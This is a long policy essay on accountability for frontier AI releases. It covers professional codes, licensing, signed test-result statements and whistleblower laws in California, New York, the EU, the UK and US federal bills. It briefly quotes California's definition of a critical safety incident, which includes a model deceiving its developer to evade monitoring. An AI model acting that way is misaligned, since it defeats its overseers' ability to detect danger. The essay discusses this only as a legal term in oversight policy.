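| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations | A working system for managing AI risks | Loss of the certificate |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has procedures for assessing AI risks and follows them. The standard doesn't set the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Managers who release a model after a failed test could probably keep their certificate if they followed the company's procedure for accepting the risk and recorded their reasons. A standard for individuals can help when a company follows its procedure and still makes a dangerous decision, because it gives one employee a duty that doesn't come from the company. But that employee can refuse to sign off on a release only if the procedure requires their signature.

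The UK is trying to turn AI assurance, the checking of AI systems by outsiders, into a profession. About 12,500 people in the UK already work in AI assurance. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to "professionalise" the market. The government launched a consortium in June 2026 to carry out the plan, as techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the tasks for the first year, including a voluntary code of ethics, a registration process and a skills framework for assessors. A year after the roadmap, the code and the skills framework were still in progress, according to techUK's *One year on*.

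The consortium is also mapping what information assessors need from the companies they examine. This may matter more than the code, because even an honest assessor can't report a result that the developer never handed over. Assessors also depend on developers for work, and ICAEW, a British accountants' body, welcomed the roadmap's attention to assessors' independence in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. Accountants, who have had a code of ethics for decades, offer both a model and a warning, since Arthur Andersen's auditors worked under such a code and still approved Enron's accounts.

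None of this covers the staff who build and test models inside a frontier developer.

### Does reading a code change what developers do?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran the best-known test, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, mostly based on dilemmas that programmers had posted online, and for each chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

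The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) and 21 of the 56 who didn't (38%) would have written test-evading software. The paper doesn't show which count belongs to which answer, but only this reading fits its finding that none of the 19 students who recognised the scandal would have written the software.

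The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference in the Volkswagen scenario is about 19 percentage points, so the code might have reduced the share of professionals willing to cheat by as much as 13 points. Participants also only said what they would do. People may behave better in a survey than with a manager waiting for the software, which makes it more worrying that 40% of the professionals chose to cheat.

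Other research is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies, mostly from business, in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), a small study without a control group, followed five student software projects that had to use a step-by-step method for ethical decisions. It found that this requirement made the students take more responsibility, even when they weren't keen on the method.

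A much larger experiment suggests that a personal promise can reduce dishonesty. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, had 21,506 people play an online game in which they could gain real money by evading tax. Of the 21 honesty oaths they tested, ten raised tax compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. McNamara and colleagues' experiment would probably have missed effects of that size, and its participants read a code but didn't promise to follow it. A professional body could reasonably ask members to make a specific written promise each time they report a test result. But the tax game didn't test whether oaths work on people whose boss wants them to cheat or who hold shares worth millions of dollars.

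Surveys of working developers suggest that lack of power is a bigger obstacle than ignorance. In *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), Miklian and Hoelscher asked a non-random sample of 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area what they would do if they felt pressure to build something that restricted people's freedoms, such as a tool for surveilling citizens. 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. Most also said their work raised ethical issues, so they weren't simply unaware of them. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), about a quarter of practitioners who had seen ethical problems in their software said they could rarely or never intervene.

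In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them about their ethical concerns. Engineers found it easiest to resolve a concern when the company shared it. When one reported a bug in a simulation used for construction cranes, the company investigated and found a data error. A worker at a payday lender saw no point in raising a concern about the whole business, since the founders would just say, "Alright, leave, I guess." Employees who depended on their job for a visa or for money had even less power. Because the engineers volunteered, the study can't show how common these experiences are, but it does explain why a professional code can fail even when everyone has read it. Engineers may recognise a problem but lack the power to get it fixed.

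### The software engineering licence that hardly anyone wanted

In 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society at first agreed to help write the examinations, as Communications of the ACM reported at the time. But in May 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing as "premature", and in June 2000 the ACM left the joint committee because it had become too closely tied to licensing, according to Communications of the ACM.

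The IEEE Computer Society continued without the ACM. With NSPE, the Texas licensing board and IEEE's American branch, it developed an examination that the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five annual sittings, and another 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any examination that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates from its member boards in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its directors decided to drop this one after April 2019.

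Other small branches of engineering did better. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compared the numbers of first-time candidates in yearly examinations.

| Examination | First-time candidates, April 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

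One reason was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering examination, and IEEE-USA noted that many competent software engineers didn't have the background for it. When the ACM studied licensing in 2001, that examination covered subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. A more basic problem was that hardly anyone needed the licence. A software engineer could spend months studying for it and then apply for the same jobs as before. Tim Miller, the director of examination services at NCEES, said it was hard to get people to sit the examination if state boards weren't regulating the profession.

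The low numbers are therefore weak evidence of whether licensed software engineers would have written safer software, but they do show that a professional body can't expect people to join a demanding scheme that gives them no new power or work. An AI safety licence would probably fail for the same reason if companies could release models without a licence-holder's signature.

### Arguments against licensing

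The ACM's task force on safety-critical software, led by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, unanimously rejected licensing under the existing engineering system. Its strongest argument was that there was no agreed body of knowledge to test. Examinations also usually took three years to update, and the public might take a licence as a guarantee that the holder could produce reliable software. These objections apply even more strongly to frontier AI, where testers still disagree about what a dangerous-capability score means.

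Supporters of licensing replied that people already depended on software. In a letter to Communications of the ACM, Thomas Moran wrote that this dependence "does not allow an indefinite wait" while researchers study reliability. That is a good reason to do something, but it doesn't show that an examination would help. A better answer is a more modest standard that forbids companies to hide test results, even while the science is unsettled. Nobody can certify that a frontier model is safe, but a competent tester can state which tests the company ran, what the scores were and whether any result is missing.

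A second argument is that licensing keeps people out of an occupation and raises prices. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) compared occupations that some US states license and others don't. They found that licensing raises wages but reduces employment, and that it cuts the total benefit workers and consumers get from an occupation by an average of 12%. Consumers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which offset 80% of the price increase, so they seem to have gained something in quality or trust.

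Licensing's effect on quality is less clear. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied data from a large online home improvement platform. They found that customers paid more attention to reviews than to whether a worker had a licence, and that stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with higher customer satisfaction. However, D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that American midwife licensing laws reduced maternal deaths by about 7% in the early twentieth century.

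These findings are compatible. Homeowners learn little from a licence because they can see whether a kitchen is badly fitted and leave a review, but a patient in 1920 couldn't tell from a few reviews which midwife was more likely to cause a fatal infection. A catastrophe caused by AI would be rarer still, and most of its victims might never have been customers, so customer satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a licence would be worthwhile.

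The burden of licensing also depends on how many people need a licence. Hur and colleagues found that licensing had only a small and often insignificant effect on engineers' wages and hours, probably because most engineers can work without a licence. If each frontier developer needed ten licensed signatories, its other staff would not have to qualify, and it could still employ a talented researcher without a degree.

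Licensing could also expose engineers to lawsuits. The ACM's task force noted that American courts had refused to recognise malpractice by software engineers, partly because software engineering was not a licensed profession. It warned that licensed engineers might need insurance, which in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year, and that courts and insurers might end up deciding what counted as good practice. A small firm of assessors would find the premium harder to pay than a frontier developer would, so a law might limit personal liability to false statements and reckless work.

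A purely voluntary scheme fails because employers can ignore the profession. Expelling an engineer from the ACM is no threat if the employer doesn't care about membership. The professional body needs the signature to be required by someone with power over the company, such as a legislature, an insurer or a government that buys AI systems.

### Choosing who signs, and what

A professional body that wants an AI safety standard first has to decide whom to cover. The ACM's task force asked whether a professional licence for software work would apply to designers, coders, testers or project managers, and found no sensible cutoff. Coverage is easier to define if the standard applies only to the people who make or certify a particular decision. For frontier AI, they would be the employees who approve dangerous-capability test results, the executive who approves a release, and the outside assessors.

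The next choice is what they have to sign. A statement that "this model is safe" would be dishonest or would never get a signature. The tester could instead sign a short statement before each release and before wide use inside the company:

- The company ran the tests listed here, in the way described.
- The list includes every result that bears on the company's danger thresholds.
- Each result is above or below the threshold, as shown.
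- The safeguards that the company's framework requires for these results are in place, or the statement names the missing ones.

The executive would sign a separate statement accepting responsibility for the release, so that managers couldn't use the tester's signature as cover for their own decision. Engineers can refuse to sign "non-conforming" work only if there is a standard to compare it with. Until regulators set a better one, that standard would be the developer's own published framework, though many of these are weak.

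A single refusal won't achieve much if managers can keep asking until somebody agrees. Suppose a company has five qualified signatories who decide independently, and each has a 26% chance of refusing to sign a false statement, the share of developers in Miklian and Hoelscher's study who would refuse or escalate. All five would refuse only about 0.1% of the time (0.26⁵). Even if each had an 80% chance of refusing, the managers would find someone to sign about two-thirds of the time. A rule that sends the first refusal straight to the board and the regulator would work much better. If the managers asked people in random order, the first person would refuse, and so trigger a report, about a quarter of the time at 26% and four times in five at 80%.

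Insurance regulation has a useful precedent for protecting people who refuse to sign. American property insurers must file a yearly opinion from a qualified actuary, who can be an employee, on whether they have set aside enough money for claims. If an insurer replaces its actuary, it must tell the state regulator and disclose any recent disagreements, and the departing actuary can respond in writing. The same rule could apply to AI developers, so that managers couldn't remove a difficult signatory without alerting the regulator.

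The signatory also needs protection from losing money. No professional body could compensate an Anthropic employee for $10 million in shares, so the employment contract would have to guarantee that if a signatory refuses in good faith, their shares keep vesting on the normal schedule. The body could offer confidential advice and pay for a lawyer. Only legislation can protect a member who takes the matter to an outsider despite a confidentiality agreement.

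Investigations would be difficult because the evidence belongs to the company. A disciplinary panel can't tell whether a member left out a bad result unless it can see the raw scores. A law could give it that access, or developers could grant it in return for being allowed to call their staff registered. The panel should punish false statements and deliberate omissions, but not honest judgments that later prove wrong, because careful people would otherwise refuse to become signatories. Since most experts work for AI companies or would like to, the majority of each panel should come from elsewhere. The panel should publish its findings, with dangerous technical details removed.

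### The failed test with a signature rule

The ACM code already calls for the engineer with the failed test and ten days until release to report the danger. A rule like NSPE's would also require the engineer to notify an appropriate authority after being overruled. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen's engineers objected to management but didn't take their concerns to the authorities.

Suppose a law now requires the signed statement, and the engineer has to sign it. The managers then have three legal options. They can add the safeguards, delay the release, or let the engineer state truthfully that the safeguards are missing and have an executive sign for the risk. They could still release the model under the third option, but the regulator would know about the failed test beforehand. If the managers think the test is flawed, they can attach their reasons to the statement. The engineer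 doesn't have to be certain that the managers are wrong, because the statement covers only the test score and the missing safeguards.

If the managers demand a clean statement, the engineer can refuse immediately, and the regulator should hear about it the same day. A disciplinary hearing would take months and couldn't stop this release, though the prospect of one might make the next person the managers ask think harder before signing. Blocking the model would then depend on the regulator's powers.

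Under today's voluntary codes, an engineer who is concerned about a model can cite the Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) code of ethics to managers and resign from the project, but the managers can acknowledge the concern and still release the model on schedule.

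## Drafting a law to protect AI whistleblowers

A whistleblower law protects workers who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. If the company then dismisses them, cuts their pay or takes their shares, they can bring a claim against it. The law can make a regulator more likely to hear about a dangerous model before its release, though it can't stop the company from releasing it.

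Congress passed laws to protect whistleblowers in American finance after disasters. The collapse of Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to Dodd-Frank, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They argue that lawmakers already know how AI companies keep insiders quiet and shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

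### Which laws are in force

California's SB 53 has protected some AI workers since January 1, 2026. New York workers rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry and was broadened in 2022. The state's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, but once it takes effect in January 2027, workers will be able to report breaches of it under section 740. UK workers rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

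The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The main proposal is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on May 15, 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsors the House version, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. The Senate bill was referred to committee the day it was introduced and had not moved as of June 2026, when Legisletter's *S. 1792* was last updated.

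Two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, tried a faster route by filing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 shows that the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which means only that senators could call it up later. A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. It includes unrelated measures on forests and water projects, so an AI section wouldn't be unusual, but it isn't clear whether the negotiators kept the amendment. AI workers can't rely on these protections unless a signed act includes them.

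The third federal proposal is a section of the June discussion draft, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan later turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In ARI's view, the FRONTIER Act doesn't give whistleblowers a way to report a violation.

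| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force, and covers the AI Act |
| UK, Employment Rights Act 1996 | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792 | No reported action since referral to committee |
| Defence bill amendment, SA 6115 | Filed in June, place in the final bill unconfirmed |
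| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft |
| New York City reward bills | Proposals, heard by the City Council in October |

A federal law could also remove existing protections. The June draft would preempt state AI laws but not laws of general application, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Section 740 would therefore probably remain in force, but SB 53's whistleblower rules might not. Before accepting preemption, a legislator should check that the federal text protects everyone the state law did.

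### Which workers to cover

The narrowest option is to protect only the staff whose job is to deal with the danger. SB 53's main protections do this, covering only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a "critical safety incident". The California Labor Code defines the term to include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

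The engineer with the failed dangerous-capability test would almost certainly qualify for protection. An engineer who maintains the company's servers might not, and a contractor wouldn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the law narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

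Nobody has published a count of covered employees. If a tenth of Anthropic's 5,300 staff worked on such risks, SB 53's special protections would cover 530 people and leave out 4,770. The critics are probably right that most workers fall outside these protections. But "illusion" goes too far, because California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute to the government or a manager. Since SB 53 is a statute, the general law protects a server engineer who reports that the company has broken it, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

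There is a reasonable case for narrow coverage. A law that invites every employee to report will expose more trade secrets, and some reports will contain details that help a spy or a terrorist. People who don't work on safety tests may also misread the tests, so officials could receive more weak reports than they can handle.

Some invented figures help judge the last worry. Suppose 2% of staff file a report each year. The 530 safety staff would file about 11, of which perhaps three (30%) would be serious. The other 4,770 employees would file about 95, of which perhaps two (2%) would be serious. Protecting everybody would therefore add about two serious reports and 93 weak ones. Checking them at 20 hours each would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly one official's working year. That is little work for two serious warnings about a frontier model, though it would be harder to justify the workload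 if rewards attracted thousands of speculative claims.

Controlling where reports go is a better way to protect secrets than limiting which workers are covered. California already exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and a legislature could require workers to send weapons-related details through a secure government channel. Narrow coverage can also leave workers unsure whether they are protected, since they can't always tell in advance whether they are "responsible" for a risk, and their employer writes the job descriptions.

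S. 1792 would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. The original bill already includes contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the defence amendment with adding them. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for work, so a tester on the payroll of an outside firm could bring a claim against that firm, but might struggle to bring one against the AI company that told the firm to remove them. The bill also leaves out unpaid advisers. A drafter could close both gaps by forbidding any company that receives a person's work from retaliating against them, whether or not it pays them.

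The EU directive is the broadest of these laws. It covers the self-employed, contractors' staff, volunteers, job applicants, former workers and shareholders, as long as they learned of the breach through work. This suits the AI industry, where academics and small testing firms often see a model before its release.

### Illegality or danger

Most whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking. This standard gives courts a clear question to answer and stops employees from turning every disagreement with management into a legal claim. But it works badly for frontier AI, because releasing a model that fails a dangerous-capability test may be legal.

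The alternative is to protect reports of danger as well. Federal law has long protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and New York's section 740 uses the same words to protect private workers. S. 1792 would protect a worker who reports a failure "to appropriately respond" to such a danger from AI, including a danger to national security. Sayidali and colleagues call this the bill's defining feature.

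Courts have worked out what the phrase means. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making the parks and parkways less safe, and the government dismissed her. The appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how bad it would be. In 2010 it held that the law protected some of her statements, without requiring her to have waited for a fatal crash.

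By that test, the engineer has a good case on severity and timing, because the harm could be enormous and the release is ten days away. Likelihood is harder to show, because nobody can say whether the chance that someone uses this model to build a weapon is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The company's own threshold helps, because managers who set it in advance can't easily argue that crossing it is trivial.

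SB 53 also protects reports of danger, but only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". Section 1107 of the California Labor Code defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes a model that could help someone kill 30 people, as well as one that could contribute to 5,000 deaths in 5,000 separate incidents. The high threshold keeps the law focused on disasters, as intended, but it means a worker has to estimate the number of victims before deciding whether it is safe to report a danger.

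SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports that the developer "has violated" the act, whether or not the report meets the casualty threshold. Large developers violate the act if they don't follow their own published safety frameworks. The past tense could matter if managers decide ten days before release to ignore the framework, because they may not yet have broken it. The EU directive handles this better because it also protects reports of breaches that are very likely to occur. A drafter can get the same result by adding the words "or is about to violate".

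S. 1792 would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, without requiring the worker to prove any further danger. The June draft has no separate category for such lapses. It incorporates the rules for federal employees, including the danger standard, by cross-reference. A court would have to decide how those rules apply to a private company, so it would be safer to spell the standard out.

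Some AI workers may already have federal protection for reporting danger. A 2013 law protects employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and several frontier developers sell to the government. It is less certain that the law protects them when the danger is unrelated to the contract. In May 2026 the Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, which would widen the group of people protected under the equivalent law for defence contractors. An AI bill should make clear that it adds to these rights and doesn't replace them.

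### How certain the worker must be

All the laws compared here protect workers who had reasonable grounds for their belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. An engineer who thinks there is a 30% chance that the test is flawed can still reasonably believe that the model is dangerous. Protecting only reports that turn out to be true would discourage false accusations, but it would also silence the engineer, who can't be sure that the test works.

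Whether a whistleblower's belief is "reasonable" can be disputed when experts disagree. The company could call respected researchers to testify that no sensible person trusts the kind of test the whistleblower relied on. To address this, the law could state that a belief is reasonable if it rests on a test the company itself uses to decide on releases.

Until 2013, UK workers also had to act in good faith to be protected, which encouraged employers to argue about grudges instead of dangers. Parliament removed that condition but let tribunals cut compensation by up to 25% for bad faith. This is a sensible compromise for AI, because an employee who is angry about a missed promotion or about to join a rival can still report a real danger.

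### Who may receive the report

Internal reporting is the quickest way to fix an honest mistake, and it keeps secrets inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must also give the person who reported a monthly update, give officers and directors a quarterly summary, and tell staff about their rights every year.

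Those intervals are too long for the engineer, because the model would go on sale about three weeks before the first monthly update was due, and the directors might not see a summary until months later. Anonymity also offers little protection when only six people have seen the result. A better rule would require any report about a pending release to reach the whole board within a day.

SB 53 lists the state attorney general and federal authorities as recipients for outside reports. It doesn't list California's emergency services office, even though developers send their incident reports there. S. 1792 lists regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US attorney general, and members and committees of Congress. Congress is a useful addition because no federal agency currently regulates frontier models, so "the appropriate regulatory official" may not exist.

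New York requires workers to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before they go to a public body. It makes exceptions, including for an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety. The rule gives the company a chance to fix the problem, but it also gives a dishonest manager time to hide the evidence. The engineer has already told the managers, so the rule wouldn't prevent a report to a public body.

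EU workers can report directly to the authorities through an encrypted tool that the European Commission's AI Office opened in November 2025. People who work with a model provider can use it anonymously and continue to exchange messages with officials afterwards. The follow-up messages matter because the first report of a technical problem will rarely contain everything an investigator needs.

Neither SB 53 nor section 740 nor S. 1792 protects a report to a journalist. The omission is odd in S. 1792, which takes its danger standard from a law that protects government employees who speak to the press, as Chambers did. Workers may need to go to the press if a regulator does nothing, but a newspaper can't keep a weapons recipe as safe as a regulator can, and publication can't be undone. The EU directive allows public disclosure if the authorities fail to act within three months (six in some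 cases), or if the worker reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest.

The list of people who can receive protected reports should also include outside assessors, because an employee may take a worrying result to them first. S. 1792 protects reports to someone "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate, which may or may not include an independent assessor, and one extra line could make clear that it does.

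### Contracts and trade secrets

A worker who can't lawfully be dismissed may still fear a lawsuit. Sayidali and colleagues recall that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. Under S. 1792, workers could not waive their rights by contract, even by agreeing to take disputes to private arbitration first, which would keep the evidence from the public. The bill doesn't specifically prevent a company from suing a worker over a confidentiality agreement. A court might treat such a lawsuit as retaliation, but the worker would have to risk that it wouldn't.

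The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, and a company could argue that copying a confidential test report was unlawful. Federal trade secrets law gives people immunity when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. If the engineer reports a danger that breaks no law, she could therefore be protected from dismissal but still face a trade secrets claim. The obvious fix is to extend the immunity to every report that the whistleblower law protects.

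Companies have a legitimate interest in limiting what whistleblowers can take. An employee who needs one page of test results shouldn't be free to take the model's weights. Under the EU directive, workers aren't liable for obtaining the information they report unless they committed a separate crime to get it, such as hacking. A US law could protect workers who copy documents that they already had permission to see and reasonably needed to show the danger.

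### Who has to prove what

Employers who dismiss someone for whistleblowing rarely put that reason in writing. They cite missed deadlines or a reorganisation, and they hold most of the evidence.

S. 1792 takes its rules of proof for complaints to the Labor Department from a federal law on airline safety. The worker has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, meaning it played some part. The employer then loses unless it proves by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. SB 53 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act use the same two steps. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that whistleblowers under Sarbanes-Oxley don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

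Suppose a judge finds that the report contributed to the engineer's dismissal but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed them anyway. If the engineer had to prove that they would have kept their job without the report, they would lose, because the chance of that is only 40%. Under the airline rule they win, because 60% isn't clear and convincing. Courts don't put a number on that phrase, but lawyers often think of it as about 75%.

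The objection is that an underperforming employee could file a report just before being dismissed and become almost impossible to remove. An employer with good records can answer this by showing that it had already begun the dismissal process. Section 740 has no special rule of this kind, so New York's protection is harder to use than its broad coverage suggests.

A worker with a good claim can also lose it by missing a deadline. S. 1792 would let workers sue in federal court up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after they learn the key facts. But they must first complain to the Labor Department and give it 180 days to decide, and the airline law allows only 90 days to file that complaint. A worker who waits a year could therefore be unable to sue, even though the court deadline is still years away. Congress should write a longer period for filing Labor Department complaints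 into the bill.

### What the worker gets back

S. 1792 offers reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. Doubling the back pay discourages employers from firing critics by making it more expensive. New York law allows punitive damages for deliberate retaliation, while SB 53 lets courts award legal fees and issue orders that stop retaliation before the trial.

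None of these laws deals clearly with shares, which are often the largest part of an AI worker's pay. Suppose the engineer earns $400,000 a year in salary and $2 million a year in shares. Being out of work for 18 months would mean losing $600,000 in salary and $3 million in shares. Double back pay would be $1.2 million if it covers only salary, but $7.2 million if it includes shares. A court might award the shares as compensation even under the narrower reading, but whistleblowers shouldn't have to risk millions of dollars on how a court interprets "back pay". The law should state that back pay includes equity, and should also forbid companies to cancel equity or block its sale because of a report.

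Money awarded after a trial doesn't help a worker pay rent in the meantime or keep a visa that depends on the job. UK employment tribunals can order an employer to keep paying a dismissed whistleblower until the hearing, if the worker applies within seven days of being dismissed and is likely to win. A similar rule would help AI workers more than a larger award three years later. Making an employer pay these wages would be unfair if it later won the case, so a legislature could pay them from a public fund.

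### Whether to pay for reports

Protection at best puts workers back where they were before they reported. A reward programme also pays them, usually with a share of the penalty that their report leads to. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Supporters say this compensates people for a ruined career and attracts lawyers who work for a share of the award. Critics fear that rewards encourage false reports and lead employees to wait for a violation to grow before they report it.

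Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers rewards, and the EU directive doesn't require them. The New York City Council bills would offer them. The city already rewards people who report idling trucks with a quarter of the fine, or $87.50 of a $350 penalty.

Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine works badly for AI. A 30% share of SB 53's $1 million maximum fine would be $300,000, and an Anthropic engineer with $10 million in shares would risk more than 30 times that. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. A 10% share of that would be about $200 million. Even one such award would attract many reports, good and bad, so an EU programme would need to cap awards.

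A more basic problem is that when a danger breaks no law, there is no penalty for the whistleblower to share. For those cases, a legislature could set up a fund that replaces the pay and equity a worker lost and adds a fixed sum if independent experts find that the warning was sound. Developers could pay for the fund through a levy.

Anthropic now has listed shares, so a worker who reports that the company misled investors about its safeguards could already qualify for an SEC whistleblower award. But the worker would have to show that the company made a false or misleading statement to investors, and a candid warning in a securities filing could defeat the claim.

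### The failed test under four laws

Unless otherwise noted, the engineer in each row works where the law applies, has already told the managers, and then reports to an authority that the law recognises. S. 1792 is only a bill, so its column shows what would happen if it passed.

| Situation | California, SB 53 | New York, section 740 | S. 1792, if passed | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who reviews test results | Probably protected | Protected | Protected | Protected if a breach of the AI Act is likely |
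| Independent contractor | Unprotected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Employee with no safety duties | Uncertain, and only for reports of lawbreaking | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Former employee | Uncertain | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Danger could kill 30 people, not thousands | Uncertain, unless the company has broken SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Uncertain, since there must still be a breach |
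| Report to a newspaper | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Uncertain, and only in the cases described above |

"Protected" here means that the engineer has a good legal claim if a court accepts that the belief was reasonable, but the company could still retaliate.

Of the laws compared here, California's matters most because many frontier developers have their headquarters there, but it is also the weakest. If the engineer is a contractor instead of an employee, the law gives no protection, even though the test result and the danger are the same. Companies often use contractors for safety testing, so California's legislature should make covering them its first change to the law.

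UK law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, with no minimum number of victims. The engineer would therefore be protected when telling managers. Going to an official is harder, because the law most readily protects reports to regulators on a government list, and Britain has no frontier AI regulator to put on it. The law might also protect going to a newspaper, but the engineer would have to believe that the information was substantially true, not act for personal gain, and show that going to the press was reasonable. Having told the employer first would count in their favour. Britain could reduce the need to go to the press by giving the AI Security Institute the legal status to receive such reports.

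The choice of authority also affects what a report can achieve. California's attorney general can protect the engineer and seek a fine, but SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general the European Commission's power to hold the model back. An engineer in San Francisco could send the same test result to the Commission's AI Office, but a California court might not hold an American employer to the EU's ban on retaliation. SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority", and adding foreign regulators would extend that protection to an engineer who warns the AI Office.

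## Raising a safety concern from inside an AI company

Whistleblower laws compensate workers after an employer has retaliated, but workers have to decide whether to speak up before they know how the employer will react. The engineer with the failed dangerous-capability test has ten days to decide. The right choice depends on the country, the contracts and the facts, so general guidance can't replace advice from a lawyer who has reviewed all three.

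### Notes, contracts and a lawyer

The engineer should start by writing down what happened while the details are fresh. A useful note includes the model, the test, the score, the threshold, the date of the conversation with the managers and their reasons for going ahead. It also separates what the engineer saw from what they suspect. For example, the engineer may have seen that the score was above the threshold and nobody added safeguards, but only suspect that the managers are hiding this from the board. If that suspicion turns out to be wrong, the company can use it to discredit everything else.

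Keeping copies of company documents is riskier than keeping notes. A company can dismiss an employee for sending a confidential test report to a personal account, even if the report is alarming. Recording a document's title and location is often safer and lets an investigator ask for it by name, although someone could alter or delete the document first. A lawyer can say whether the law protects making a copy.

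The engineer also needs to read every contract they have signed, including the rules of the share plan. The most important terms to look for are an exception for reports to the government, a ban on criticising the company, and any power to cancel shares or block their sale.

OpenAI's exit agreements show why the share rules matter. Until May 2024, the company's documents let it cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left that April. After Vox reported the terms, Altman said that he hadn't known about them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and carried Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but departing employees had no way of knowing that the company wouldn't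 use the power.

OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week and said it would release former employees from them. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the company credit but warned that staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was removing them and wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern.

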